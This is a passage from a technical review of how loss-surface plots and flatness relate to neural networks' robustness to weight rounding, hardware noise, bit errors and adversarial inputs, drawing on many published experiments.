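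Ding and colleagues use a similar method and show that it corrects the misleading bowl shapes. Their plots have a clear downhill direction around untrained weights, and the centre looks like a minimum only near the end of training. They scale each direction by the norm of all the weights, because normalising filter by filter would tilt the plane away from the path.

A plot of this kind can still misrepresent the training path, because the path leaves the plane. The network at a given point in training and the network at the matching position on the surface have different weights and may have different losses. Ding and colleagues measure the discrepancy as the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two losses, averaged over the path. Memmesheimer and Klos choose a plane that contains both the initial and final weights, so the plot is exact at both ends of the path.

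Changing the directions can alter the apparent shape without changing the conclusion. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) compares principal components with random directions for networks that learn to control a cart-pole system and a spacecraft. One random surface was a shallow arch instead of a well-defined basin, but for the spacecraft, both choices led to the same interpretation of the algorithm in the paper. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) favors Hessian eigenvectors because the freedom to rescale layers can make random projections uninformative about gradient descent.

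| Directions | What the surface shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The average effect of undirected shifts | Almost always misses rare steep or descending directions |
| Hessian eigenvectors | The most extreme curvatures at the trained weights | Reliable only for small shifts, and sensitive to weight scale |
| Principal components of the training path | The region that training passed through | Leaves out directions that training did not take |
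| Gradient | The steepest immediate slope | Close to zero once training has converged |
| Result of a worst-case search | High loss within a chosen distance | A better search might find a higher loss |

A worst-case search can take little computation. The gradient is zero at an exact minimum, so the search first shifts the million-weight network by a random step δ of length 1. The gradient there is Hδ. The step's component along the steep direction is typically about 0.001, and multiplying it by the curvature of 1,000 gives 1. The other components together have a length of about 1, and multiplying them by their curvature of 0.001 gives 0.001. The gradient therefore points almost exactly along the steep direction, so a single gradient computation finds a direction that hundreds of thousands of random draws would miss.

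Real networks have more than one steep direction, and their curvature changes with distance, so a proper search takes several steps and should start from several points. The sharpness it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. We can then plot the loss surface with the direction from the search on one axis and a random direction on the other. For the million-weight network, this plot would show a long, narrow trench, with the random direction running along the floor and the steep one up the walls.

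## Robustness to damaged or imprecise weights

Rounding, electrical noise and memory faults change the weights themselves, so whether a loss surface predicts their effects depends mainly on premise 3, which requires the errors to resemble the plotted shifts. Some of these errors are far too large for any plot to cover.

### How far each kind of error moves the weights

Quantisation rounds weights to evenly spaced levels so that each weight takes fewer bits to store. Eight bits allow 256 levels and four bits allow 16. Rounding moves a weight within the range of these levels by at most half the gap between neighbouring levels. Analogue chips store weights as electrical conductances, which vary slightly at random.

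How much a flipped bit changes a weight depends on which part of the number the bit encodes. A 32-bit floating-point number has 23 bits for its digits, 8 for its exponent, which sets its scale, and 1 for its sign. Flipping the last digit bit changes a weight by about one part in ten million, while flipping an exponent bit can turn 0.002 into about 6.8 × 10³⁵.

The table gives these errors as distances along the axis of a filter-normalised plot, where a = 1 is a shift with the same norm as the filter. The values are for a hypothetical filter with 576 weights, a norm of 1, and a largest weight four times the root-mean-square weight.

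| Error | Length of the shift, as a value of a |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.009 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.15 |
| Analogue noise of 5% of the largest weight | 0.2 |
| Sign-bit error in one 8-bit weight | 0.17 |
| Exponent error that turns 0.002 into 6.8 × 10³⁵ | 6.8 × 10³⁵ |

A plot from −1 to 1 covers every row except the last. Rounding and analogue noise also resemble a shift in a random direction, because they change all the weights slightly. A bit error makes a large change to a single weight, so a plot along random directions can miss its effect even when the plot's range covers the length of the shift.

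### Rounding errors and curvature

Let δ be the gap between levels. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −δ/2 and δ/2, each has a variance of δ²/12. The formula for average-case sharpness then gives an average rise in loss of

δ²/24 · tr(H)

*TPV* (2025) derives the closely related result that the variance of the network's predictions is about δ²/12 · tr(H). The derivation assumes a network with one output, trained with squared loss to a minimum where the remaining errors are small. In the three-weight layer, whose trace is 102, a gap of δ = 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.04. Going from eight bits to four over the same range makes δ 17 times as large, so the predicted rise in loss is 17² = 289 times as large.

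Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, compared loss surfaces with measured quantisation error. They trained a language model with 160 million weights at several learning rates (step sizes used in training). For each rate, they plotted the loss on the plane through the final weights, the weights from 2,000 steps earlier and the final weights after 4-bit quantisation. This plane includes the actual disturbance from quantisation, so premise 3 holds for it by construction.

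Quantisation moved the weights further in the models trained at higher learning rates, but these models also had flatter basins, and their loss rose less. Predicting the rise in loss would have required knowing both how far the weights moved and how flat the basin was.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tracked the Hessian during training. Its trace stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when they lowered the rate at the end, and the 4-bit error did the same. The largest eigenvalue was a less reliable indicator of this error because it also rose briefly early in training, while the other curvatures stayed low. This fits the formula, in which the largest eigenvalue counts only as part of the trace.

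The amount of training data does not explain the pattern. Models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) had similar quantisation errors once the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, a public model with 3 billion weights, the error stayed fairly constant for about ten trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. The slope at the trained weights does not explain the pattern either, since models trained with two different optimisers had different gradient norms but nearly identical quantisation errors. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present the role of curvature as a hypothesis, which is appropriate because changing the learning rate changes much more than curvature.

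Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, argues that flatness does not protect a model from 4-bit rounding. Armstrong quantised 154 saved versions of Pythia-160m, a public language model:

| Training step | Perplexity before rounding | Increase from 4-bit rounding | Increase from 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

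Armstrong concludes from the contrast between the last two columns that late training moves weights to values poorly suited to the 4-bit levels. Armstrong also claims that such a model can have almost no curvature, but reports no Hessian measurements.

Rising curvature could produce similar numbers. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so at the last step 4-bit rounding raised the loss by about 1.82 and 8-bit rounding by about 0.008, a ratio of about 230, not far from the predicted 289. The 8-bit damage also grew about sevenfold over the same period, which would be surprising if the problem were specific to four bits. This check is rough because the two formats use ranges computed over different groups of weights and the quadratic formula is unreliable for a rise as large as 1.82. But the learning rate was falling throughout, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured rising curvature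 under that condition in a model of the same design.

Curvature at the trained weights can understate the damage from changing them. *WinQ* (2026) examines a Llama model with about a billion weights, trained to work with rounded weights. The Hessian's eigenvalues were larger on the line between the trained and rounded weights than at the trained weights. A plot that includes the rounded weights can show this increase, which the Hessian's trace at the trained weights does not measure.

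Training for flatness has so far brought modest gains. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the perplexity of a small language model, Pythia-70M, by 11.12% after training with AdamW and by about 10.4% after training with AdamW and SAM. With the Muon optimiser, the best sharpness-aware version reduced the increase from 10.96% to 10.20%. The sharpness-aware step brought no such benefit with SGD, and it mattered less than the choice of optimiser.

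### Noise in analogue hardware

Random noise in every weight is the disturbance that a random loss surface represents best. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, simulated it in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, as the hardware does. They also trained some networks with noise already added to the weights:

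| Noise during training | Accuracy without noise | With noise of 0.03 | With noise of 0.05 | With noise of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

Among networks trained with noise, those trained with more noise than they would later be exposed to did best at every noise level. SAM did better still when the noise was small, but lost much of its advantage when the noise was large. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this loss to large uphill steps during training, which can move the weights to where the gradient is nearly zero, so the network learns little from those steps.

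Their results also show a risk in plotting surfaces on training data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of images, the network trained with noise of 0.08 had, at every noise level, the highest loss on training images but the highest accuracy on test images. The average loss under random noise is the average height of a random loss surface, so ranking the networks by surfaces computed on training images would have put the best one last.

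Noise can also depend on the size of each weight. In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that larger weights tend to align with directions of greater curvature. Errors proportional to each weight could therefore do more damage than a random shift of the same length. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) injects simulated hardware noise one layer at a time, which avoids having to guess the right axes for a loss surface.

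### Training against bit errors

*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* tests whether flatness also helps against errors as large as those in the exponent. Pranto and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows with the Hessian trace, which they estimate from the 50 largest eigenvalues. They then introduce single-bit errors into the trained network and measure its accuracy on test images. They call a weight erratic if one bit error in it can reduce the network's accuracy by more than 10%.

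| Network and data | Erratic weights, standard training | Erratic weights, Hessian-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| BaseNet, MNIST | 48.27% | 38.83% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 46.57% | 34.59% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 40.12% | 33.6% |
| DeiT-tiny, ImageNet | 43.67% | 36.84% |

Pranto and colleagues tested all 32 bits of every weight in the two MNIST networks, only the exponent bits in ResNet18, and only the most significant exponent bit in the ImageNet networks. They also report a fall from 43.35% to 36.59% for ResNet50 on ImageNet, although their weight counts imply about 38.3% and 32.3%. Accuracy without errors changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

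The networks also withstood more bit errors chosen to do as much damage as possible. Reducing an ImageNet ResNet18 to 0.1% accuracy, the level of guessing, took 31 such errors instead of 13. For ResNet50 it took 29 instead of 11.

To see whether the loss surface had become flatter, Pranto and colleagues plotted it separately for each of LeNet's five layers. They compared standard training, their own method and HERO, an earlier method meant to protect networks from small weight errors. With their method, the surfaces of the three fully connected layers near the output flattened most, and those of the two convolutional layers near the input changed less.

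The bit-error tests roughly agree with the plots. The share of erratic weights fell from 47.81% to 35.61% in LeNet's fully connected layers and from 65.71% to 56.38% in its convolutional layers. However, the surfaces were compared by eye, and *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that visual inspection does not give a clear picture of flatness.

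### Whether flatness caused the improvement

SAM could have served as an independent test of flatness. On BaseNet, a small network with about 22,000 weights, it left the share of erratic weights almost unchanged:

| Training method, BaseNet | Estimated Hessian trace | Erratic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 123.68 | 48.27% |
| AdaHessian, an optimiser that uses curvature | 126.67 | 47.72% |
| SAM | 134.08 | 48.63% |
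| Hessian-aware | 86.94 | 38.83% |

SAM did not lower the trace here, so its failure to substantially reduce the number of erratic weights is not evidence against flatness. The one method in the table that lowered the trace was also the only one that substantially reduced that number. Flatness could be the reason, but so could any other feature specific to that method. The trace estimates also varied widely, with standard deviations between 39 and 75.

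One such difference is the optimiser. Pranto and colleagues trained the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with SGD, but for their own method they used RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight. Different optimisers can produce weights with different sizes and signs, which may affect how much damage a bit error does. Training a network with RMSProp and no penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from the optimiser.

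The results for individual layers also only partly fit the flatness explanation. For ResNet50, the penalty covered only the last layer, yet the share of erratic weights fell by 6.0 percentage points in the convolutional layers and 5.4 in the fully connected layer. Flattening the loss surface for the last layer's weights might make the network more tolerant of errors in earlier layers, but the additional training could also have changed those layers in other ways.

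Pranto and colleagues plotted surfaces for two convolutional layers from a ResNet18 residual block, and these looked similar under both training methods. But the share of erratic weights across the convolutional layers fell from 40.07% to 33.57%. The two plotted layers may have been exceptions, but if they were typical, the networks became more resilient without any visible change in the surface.

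A more basic objection is that the damaging errors are usually far larger than the perturbations the surface covers. In both MNIST networks, more than 90% of these errors were in the most significant exponent bit, where an error usually makes a weight enormous. A surface that is flat up to a = 1 gives almost no information about the loss at a = 10³⁵.

At that distance, the sign of the weight may matter more than curvature. Suppose an error makes one weight of a ReLU neuron enormous. If the weight and its input are both positive, the neuron's output is also enormous and outweighs the other signals. If the weight is negative and the input positive, the neuron outputs zero, and the network loses only that neuron. This could explain why slightly fewer than half of the weights are erratic after standard training. A training method could then reduce that share by making more weights negative or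 more inputs zero, without flattening the loss surface. Comparing the signs of the weights and the number of zero inputs between the two networks would test this explanation.

Pranto and colleagues' quantisation results are better evidence for flatness, because rounding errors stay within the plotted range. In one test, they stored the fully connected layers with only two bits per weight and the convolutional layers with four. LeNet's accuracy was 73.90% with Hessian-aware training and 57.03% with standard training. For ResNet18, the figures were 78.69% and 68.19%. In LeNet, the loss surfaces of the layers with the coarsest rounding had also flattened most.

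Hessian-aware training helped less consistently with four bits throughout. It raised ResNet18's accuracy from 88.01% to 90.26% but lowered LeNet's from 98.70% to 97.37%. The difference in optimisers also affects these comparisons.

### Bit errors in integer weights

Many deployed networks store weights as 8-bit integers, so a bit error cannot produce an astronomically large weight. A sign-bit error changes a weight by about the magnitude of the largest weight in the layer. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) estimated the damage from such errors in a ResNet-18 by multiplying each weight's gradient by the size of the error. The most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the total estimated damage, and the most sensitive weight was at least 10,000 times as sensitive as the median.

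Rahaman and Bhunia also tested a network with Hessian-aware training. They set a sensitivity threshold that 1.00% of the weights in the normally trained network exceeded. In the Hessian-aware network, 1.01% of the weights exceeded it. This suggests that lower curvature does not necessarily protect the most sensitive weights. The result does not directly contradict Pranto and colleagues, who used floating-point weights and measured accuracy instead of estimating damage from gradients.

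Their own method adds two penalties. One limits the largest weights in each layer, which makes the bit errors smaller, and the other lowers the gradients of the most sensitive weights. With 8-bit weights, limiting the largest weights produced most of the improvement. Lowering the gradients alone made the network look less sensitive but did not reduce the measured damage. Much of the gain therefore came from smaller bit errors, which would not make the loss surface look flatter on axes with a fixed scale.

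*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) analyses other influences on bit-error damage, including the number format, the number of inputs to each neuron, the share of weights that are zero and the network's depth. Networks with similar curvature can differ in all of these.

Random bit errors can also cause rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials with random bit errors in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. At that rate, a test of only ten trials would have a 59% chance of missing these failures entirely.

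## Robustness to altered inputs

For altered inputs, the inference depends on premise 3, which links tolerance of shifted weights to tolerance of changed inputs. Some mathematics supports this link for a single layer, but in fewer cases than the claim needs. The experiments seem to conflict, partly because they plot different losses.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. For photographs, a common rule is to change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that people rarely notice.

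The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel up or down by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and resets any pixel that has passed the limit to the limit.

Tiny changes to an image can do a lot of damage because their effects add up over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a network computes a score by multiplying each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. Moving every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction changes the score by about 0.96. If each value moves up or down at random instead, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by only 0.017.

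Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

min over w of [ average over examples x of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w, x + δ) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, δ is the change to the input and ε is the limit on the size of δ. The quantity in square brackets is the adversarial loss. The formula resembles SAM's, but adversarial training finds a separate harmful change to each example instead of one harmful shift of the weights.

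An input-space surface uses the same recipe as a weight-space surface with the roles reversed. The weights stay fixed, and the program shifts an image x along two patterns of pixel changes, d and e:

f(a, b) = ℓ(w, x + a·d + b·e)

To compute a weight-space surface of the adversarial loss, the program shifts the weights to each grid point, attacks the shifted network and records its loss on the altered images.

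### When an input change equals a weight change

Suppose a layer multiplies its input features x by a weight matrix W. If an attack changes the features from x to x + Ax, where A is a matrix, the layer's output becomes

W(I + A)x = (W + WA)x

The left side is the original layer applied to altered features, and the right side is a layer with altered weights applied to the original features. Both pass the same output to the rest of the network. Any change d to a non-zero x can be written as Ax, with A = d·xᵀ/‖x‖².

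For instance, let W = (2, 1) and x = (3, 4), so the output is 10. Changing the features by (0.3, −0.4) raises the output to 10.2. Changing the weights by (0.024, 0.032) instead also gives 10.2.

The same weight shift leaves the output of a second example, with features (4, −3), unchanged at 5. To raise that output too, an attacker would change its features in a different way, which corresponds to a different weight shift. An attacker can choose a new A for every image, but each point on a weight-space surface corresponds to a single shift applied to all images.

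The identity has other limits:

- A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, but produces 1,024 outputs for a CIFAR-10 image if it is applied at every position. Pixel changes can alter these outputs in many ways that no shift of 27 weights can reproduce.
- Skip connections carry the altered features past the layer. A weight shift inside the layer has no effect on that second path.
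- In deeper layers, x is not the image but whatever the earlier layers make of it. These layers may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, used the link between features and weights to explain generalisation. They relate it to two things: how well the training data represent the underlying distribution, and feature robustness, which is how little the loss changes when the features change slightly. As *FAM* (2023) summarises the result, relative flatness describes feature robustness exactly at a local minimum, provided that small changes to the features do not change the correct label. A simplified version of the measure is

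‖W‖² · tr(H)

where H is the Hessian for that layer's weights. It is small when the surface is flat, and multiplying by ‖W‖² corrects for the overall scale of the layer. But the trace treats all directions alike, while an attacker looks for the worst one. A theory that links average feature changes to generalisation does not by itself cover attacks.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) extended the argument back to the input in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. An input change of length δ changes the features by at most Lδ/r relative to their size, where L is the largest factor by which the earlier layers can stretch a distance and r is the smallest norm of the features. If L is 20, r is 10 and δ is 0.1, the features change by at most 20%, which corresponds to shifting the next layer's weights by at most 20% of their norm. If L were 2,000, the limit would be 2,000%,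 far outside the range of any useful plot. The single-layer surface could be identical in both cases because it does not depend on L.

### Two networks with similar weight-space surfaces

*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence against the inference. It compares two residual networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. Both were about 90% accurate on unaltered images. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8, accuracy was 0.0% for the first network and 44.71% for the second.

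Both weight-space surfaces were wide and flat, with no obvious difference between them. In input space, however, the ordinary network's image sat in a small, steep valley, while the adversarially trained network's image sat in a wide, much flatter one.

Yu and colleagues compared the surfaces of only two networks, and did so by eye, so their result cannot show that weight-space flatness never correlates with robustness to altered inputs. It does show that a flat surface is not a sufficient test of robustness, because one of the networks with a flat surface failed completely under attack.

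Input-space surfaces also depend on the directions chosen. Yu and colleagues plotted the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which is zero at the decision boundary, where the network changes its answer. The image was far from this boundary along a random direction, but in some cases less than one pixel level from it along the directions used by three attacks. A plot along random input directions can therefore make a vulnerable network look safe, for the same reason that random weight directions miss rare steep ones.

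Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, found that an adversarially trained network for MNIST digits had a plateau around its input. The plateau ended where pixels had changed by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit used in training. They also replaced visual comparison with a score. An algorithm searches for the allowed input change that most alters the network's predicted probabilities, and the score is one divided by the size of the change in those probabilities.

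| Network on MNIST | Training | Robustness score | Accuracy under 30-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 73.36 | 0.73% |
| Fully connected | Early adversarial method | 80.43 | 4.43% |
| Fully connected | Min-max adversarial training | 297.2 | 82.9% |
| LeNet | Ordinary | 93.8 | 2.82% |
| LeNet | Early adversarial method | 264.7 | 51.8% |
| LeNet | Min-max adversarial training | 958.4 | 92.3% |

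The score ranks the three versions of each network correctly. The only error across the two designs is a small one, with the undefended LeNet scoring higher than the fully connected network with 4.43% accuracy. The close match is expected because the score comes from a worst-case search over the same kind of input changes, which makes it more like a second attack than an independent prediction.

Researchers have also drawn input-space surfaces for unintentional corruption, such as fog and sensor noise. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ranked the channels in the first stage of a ResNet-18 by how much such corruption changed their outputs. They kept only the more stable half or only the less stable half, then retrained an output layer on clean images. The network with the more stable half lost less accuracy under corruption and had a flatter input-space surface.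 Some flattening was to be expected, since they had selected those channels for changing little when the input changed.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* disputes the weight-space part of the 2018 result. According to this paper, Yu and colleagues generated adversarial images once, for the unshifted network, and reused them as the weights moved. Yu and colleagues describe their weight-space settings only as similar to those of Li et al., who plotted the loss on unaltered images. Neither procedure generates new adversarial images for each shifted network.

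Fixed adversarial images make the loss look too low away from the centre. For example, if a score has weights (1, 0.1) and an attacker lowers both inputs by 0.1, the score falls by 0.11. If the second weight then shifts to −0.1, the same input change lowers the score by only 0.09. A new attack would still lower the first input but raise the second, and the score would fall by 0.11 again. The shifted network is as vulnerable as before, but a plot with fixed images would make it look less vulnerable.

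The paper therefore repeats the PGD attack at every point on its own surfaces. The main experiment trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of the residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with adversarial training. Test accuracy under attack peaked at epoch 103, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Until then, the surface was flat and accuracy under attack was similar on training and test images. Afterwards, the surface became sharper as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. By the end, accuracy under attack was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. The same pattern appeared with other network designs, datasets and learning-rate schedules.

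Most of these plots use one direction instead of two. A two-dimensional surface of one network took about four days to compute on a single graphics processor, compared with about two hours for a line. The paper checks the lines by repeating them along ten random directions, which gave nearly the same shapes. It also checks them against full surfaces at epochs 100, 140 and 200, which became sharper too.

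Those two-dimensional plots show the relative loss, |g(a, b) − g(0, 0)|, where g is the adversarial loss. Adversarial training seldom brings this loss close to zero, so the centres of different networks have different heights, and subtracting them makes the shapes easier to compare. But the subtraction also removes each network's loss under attack, so two networks with adversarial losses of 0.5 and 3 can have identical relative surfaces. The absolute value also turns any dip below the centre into a bump, so a reader cannot see where a shift in the weights would have lowered the loss.

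The ten random directions gave similar results, even though much steeper directions exist. Random shifts of the weights raised the adversarial loss noticeably only when they were as large as the weights. A shift chosen to increase this loss raised it much more at only 0.5% of the weights' size.

#### A flatter surface and a smaller gap

Across several versions of adversarial training, networks with flatter loss surfaces had a smaller gap between accuracy under attack on training images and on test images. A small gap alone does not make a network robust, because its accuracy under attack on test images equals its accuracy under attack on training images minus the gap. Stopping training early gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but not the most robust network, because accuracy under attack was only about 60% even on training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust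 Generalization* concludes that flatness helps on test images only if training has gone far enough.

The paper tests whether flattening the surface helps, using the training method it is named after. In each step, the algorithm finds harmful changes to the inputs, then a harmful shift of the weights, and updates the network using the loss with both in place. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the best test accuracy under attack from 52.79% to 55.39%. At the end of training, accuracy under attack was 54.73% with the method and 44.44% without it, so most of the late decline disappeared. The method also lowered accuracy on unaltered images at the best epoch from 85.57% to 82.00%.

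This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the flatness deliberately. But flatness alone does not explain the results. Training with random weight shifts as large as the weights produced a surface about as flat, but made the network less robust because shifts that large interfered with learning. Making the harmful shifts larger also kept flattening the surface after robustness had started to fall.

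Stutz and colleagues measured flatness on test examples instead of comparing loss surfaces visually. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in adversarial loss over random weight shifts, with each layer moving by up to half its norm. Their worst-case measure uses harmful shifts found by searching within a much smaller radius. Across many training methods on CIFAR-10, networks with lower adversarial loss on test images tended to be flatter by the average-case measure. The relationship was weaker for the worst-case measure.

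The plots were less reliable than the measurements. Training with smaller batches or with Adam made a network more robust but did not make its surface look flatter. A network trained with harmful weight shifts looked flat along random directions but particularly sharp along harmful ones. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not track robustness at all. Doubling the scale of the network lowered the eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and halving the scale raised it to 7,936, but neither change affected the predictions.

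Confidence may explain part of the relationship. A very confident network has a high loss on the examples it gets wrong, and small weight shifts can change that loss a lot. Stutz and colleagues found that label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions, lowered the adversarial loss without a similar fall in errors under attack. A comparison based on errors is therefore a useful check on one based on the loss.

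| Work | What moves | Loss on the vertical axis | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (2018), first plot | Weights | No new attack at each point | Accuracy under attack |
| Yu and colleagues (2018), second plot | One input | Loss on the shifted input | Accuracy under attack |
| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | Weights | Adversarial loss, with a new attack at each point | Gap between training and test images |
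| Stutz and colleagues | Weights | Adversarial loss, with a new attack at each point | Adversarial loss on test images |

These findings are compatible because they concern different losses. A network can have a flat surface for the ordinary loss and still fail under attack, while among adversarially trained networks, a flat surface for the adversarial loss goes with robustness that carries over to new images. Stutz and colleagues say that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to indicate robustness to attacks. Someone who has only plots of the ordinary loss, such as Lee's single-layer plots, therefore cannot rely on the positive results.

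Even a surface for the adversarial loss can mislead if the attack used to compute it is weak. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, report a network trained against FGSM that was 78.4% accurate under that one-step attack and 0.0% accurate under a 50-step PGD attack. A weight-space surface computed with FGSM would have shown a misleadingly low loss at its centre, where the trained weights lie.

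The cause lies in input space. FGSM relies on the loss rising linearly as the image changes, and Li and Yu found that this abruptly stopped being true in the same epoch in which accuracy under PGD collapsed. When they added a penalty for departures from linearity, training still needed only one attack step per update, and the network was 49.6% accurate under the 50-step attack. This suggests that smoothness in input space matters, although they also changed the loss that the attack maximises.

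### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measured flatness at adversarial examples. They used ten steps of PGD to attack four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After each step, they computed the relative sharpness of the last layer's weights, using only the altered image.

On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about three attack steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the image through a sharp region into a flat one where the network still gave the wrong answer. Walter and colleagues call this flat region an uncanny valley, although the loss there is high.

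Their formula for relative sharpness explains the pattern. For one example, with cross-entropy loss, it is

‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the vector of features entering the last layer and pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j. The correct label does not appear anywhere in the formula. Suppose there are two classes and the first two factors stay constant:

| Stage of the attack | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) |
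|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boundary between the classes | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| End of the attack | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 |

The surface is equally flat in the first and last rows because the network is equally confident in both. Flatness here measures the network's confidence in its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

Networks adversarially trained against changes of up to 3 pixel levels still reached flat regions, but later in the attack than networks without adversarial training. Those trained against changes of more than 5 levels mostly stayed in sharp regions, even when Walter and colleagues used 20 or 50 attack steps and allowed larger changes. The more robust networks were therefore often sharper at the attacked images, probably because the attack left them unsure instead of confidently wrong. In language models, attacks on the prompt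 seldom reached a truly flat region. Walter and colleagues suggest this is because text changes in whole tokens and the available attacks are relatively weak.

In their later paper, Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. If the last layer is flat at an example and its curvature cannot change too quickly, the loss stays nearly constant within some distance of that example's features. The factor L converts this distance into a distance in input space. Flatness at the example implies nothing about the loss beyond that distance, and the attacks show that the network can confidently misclassify inputs there.

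They focus on the last layer because, in a ReLU network, the curvature in earlier layers derives from the curvature in the last. If the last layer's curvature is zero, the curvature in every earlier layer is also zero, but a small curvature can grow as it propagates backward because each layer's weights multiply it.

### Why curvature alone is not a certificate

A robustness certificate is a proven distance within which no change to an input can raise the loss by more than a stated amount. Walter and colleagues derive such a distance from relative sharpness, but say they do not intend it as a tight practical guarantee. Opazo shows that this distance can be too long, whereas a loose certificate normally errs on the safe side by giving one that is too short.

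The error comes from keeping only the curvature and leaving out the slope. An attacker works on one example at a time, and the slopes of individual examples can be large even at a minimum of the training loss, where they cancel one another and average to zero.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1. Two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The best possible classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Raising the score for label 1 would then lower the loss on the first two examples and raise it on the third, and the slopes of the three losses add up to zero.

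Changing the input of a label-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232. The curvature formula gives an upper bound of 0.000011 for this rise, which is too low by a factor of more than 210. If the permitted rise is 0.0001, the formula certifies every change of up to 0.0299. The change of 0.01 is well within that limit but raises the loss by 23 times the permitted amount.

Opazo then took five residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 2,048 test images, giving 10,240 pairs of network and image. For each pair, he shifted the features entering the last layer in the direction that raised the loss fastest. When the shift was 0.1% of the features' length, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term, and the slope term, which the curvature-only estimate omits, was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. When the loss was allowed to rise by at most 0.10,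 the distance calculated from curvature alone was too large for 24.43% of the pairs. The curvature term can also become 100 times as large because the same vector can be added to every row of the last layer.

The proposed repair puts the slope back. If g is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to its features, a feature change d raises the loss by at most

‖g‖ · ‖d‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

where D is the largest distance between any two rows of the last layer's weights. Adding the same vector to every row leaves D unchanged. Setting this bound equal to the permitted rise and solving for ‖d‖ gives a safe distance. In the counterexample, ‖g‖ is 0.231 and D is 0.693, so the distance is about 0.00043 instead of 0.0299.

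The new bound held in all of Opazo's tests, but it became loose for larger shifts. It was typically 4% above the actual rise for the smallest shifts and 38 times the actual rise when the features moved by 1% of their length. It also certifies only changes to features. Converting such a change to a distance in input space requires dividing by L, a limit on how much the earlier layers can stretch a change, which must be proved separately.

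Even when the network is confident, low curvature alone does not certify robustness. With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, the slope is (1 − p)D and the largest curvature is p(1 − p)D². Both shrink in the same proportion as p approaches 1, so the slope still matters more for small changes. The weaker claim still holds in this layer, because a confident, correct prediction has both a small slope and a small curvature.

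The same cancellation affects ordinary loss surfaces. A plot of the average loss can be level at its centre even though the losses for individual examples slope steeply in opposing directions. Plotting a few examples separately, or reporting the average length of their individual gradients, would reveal this.

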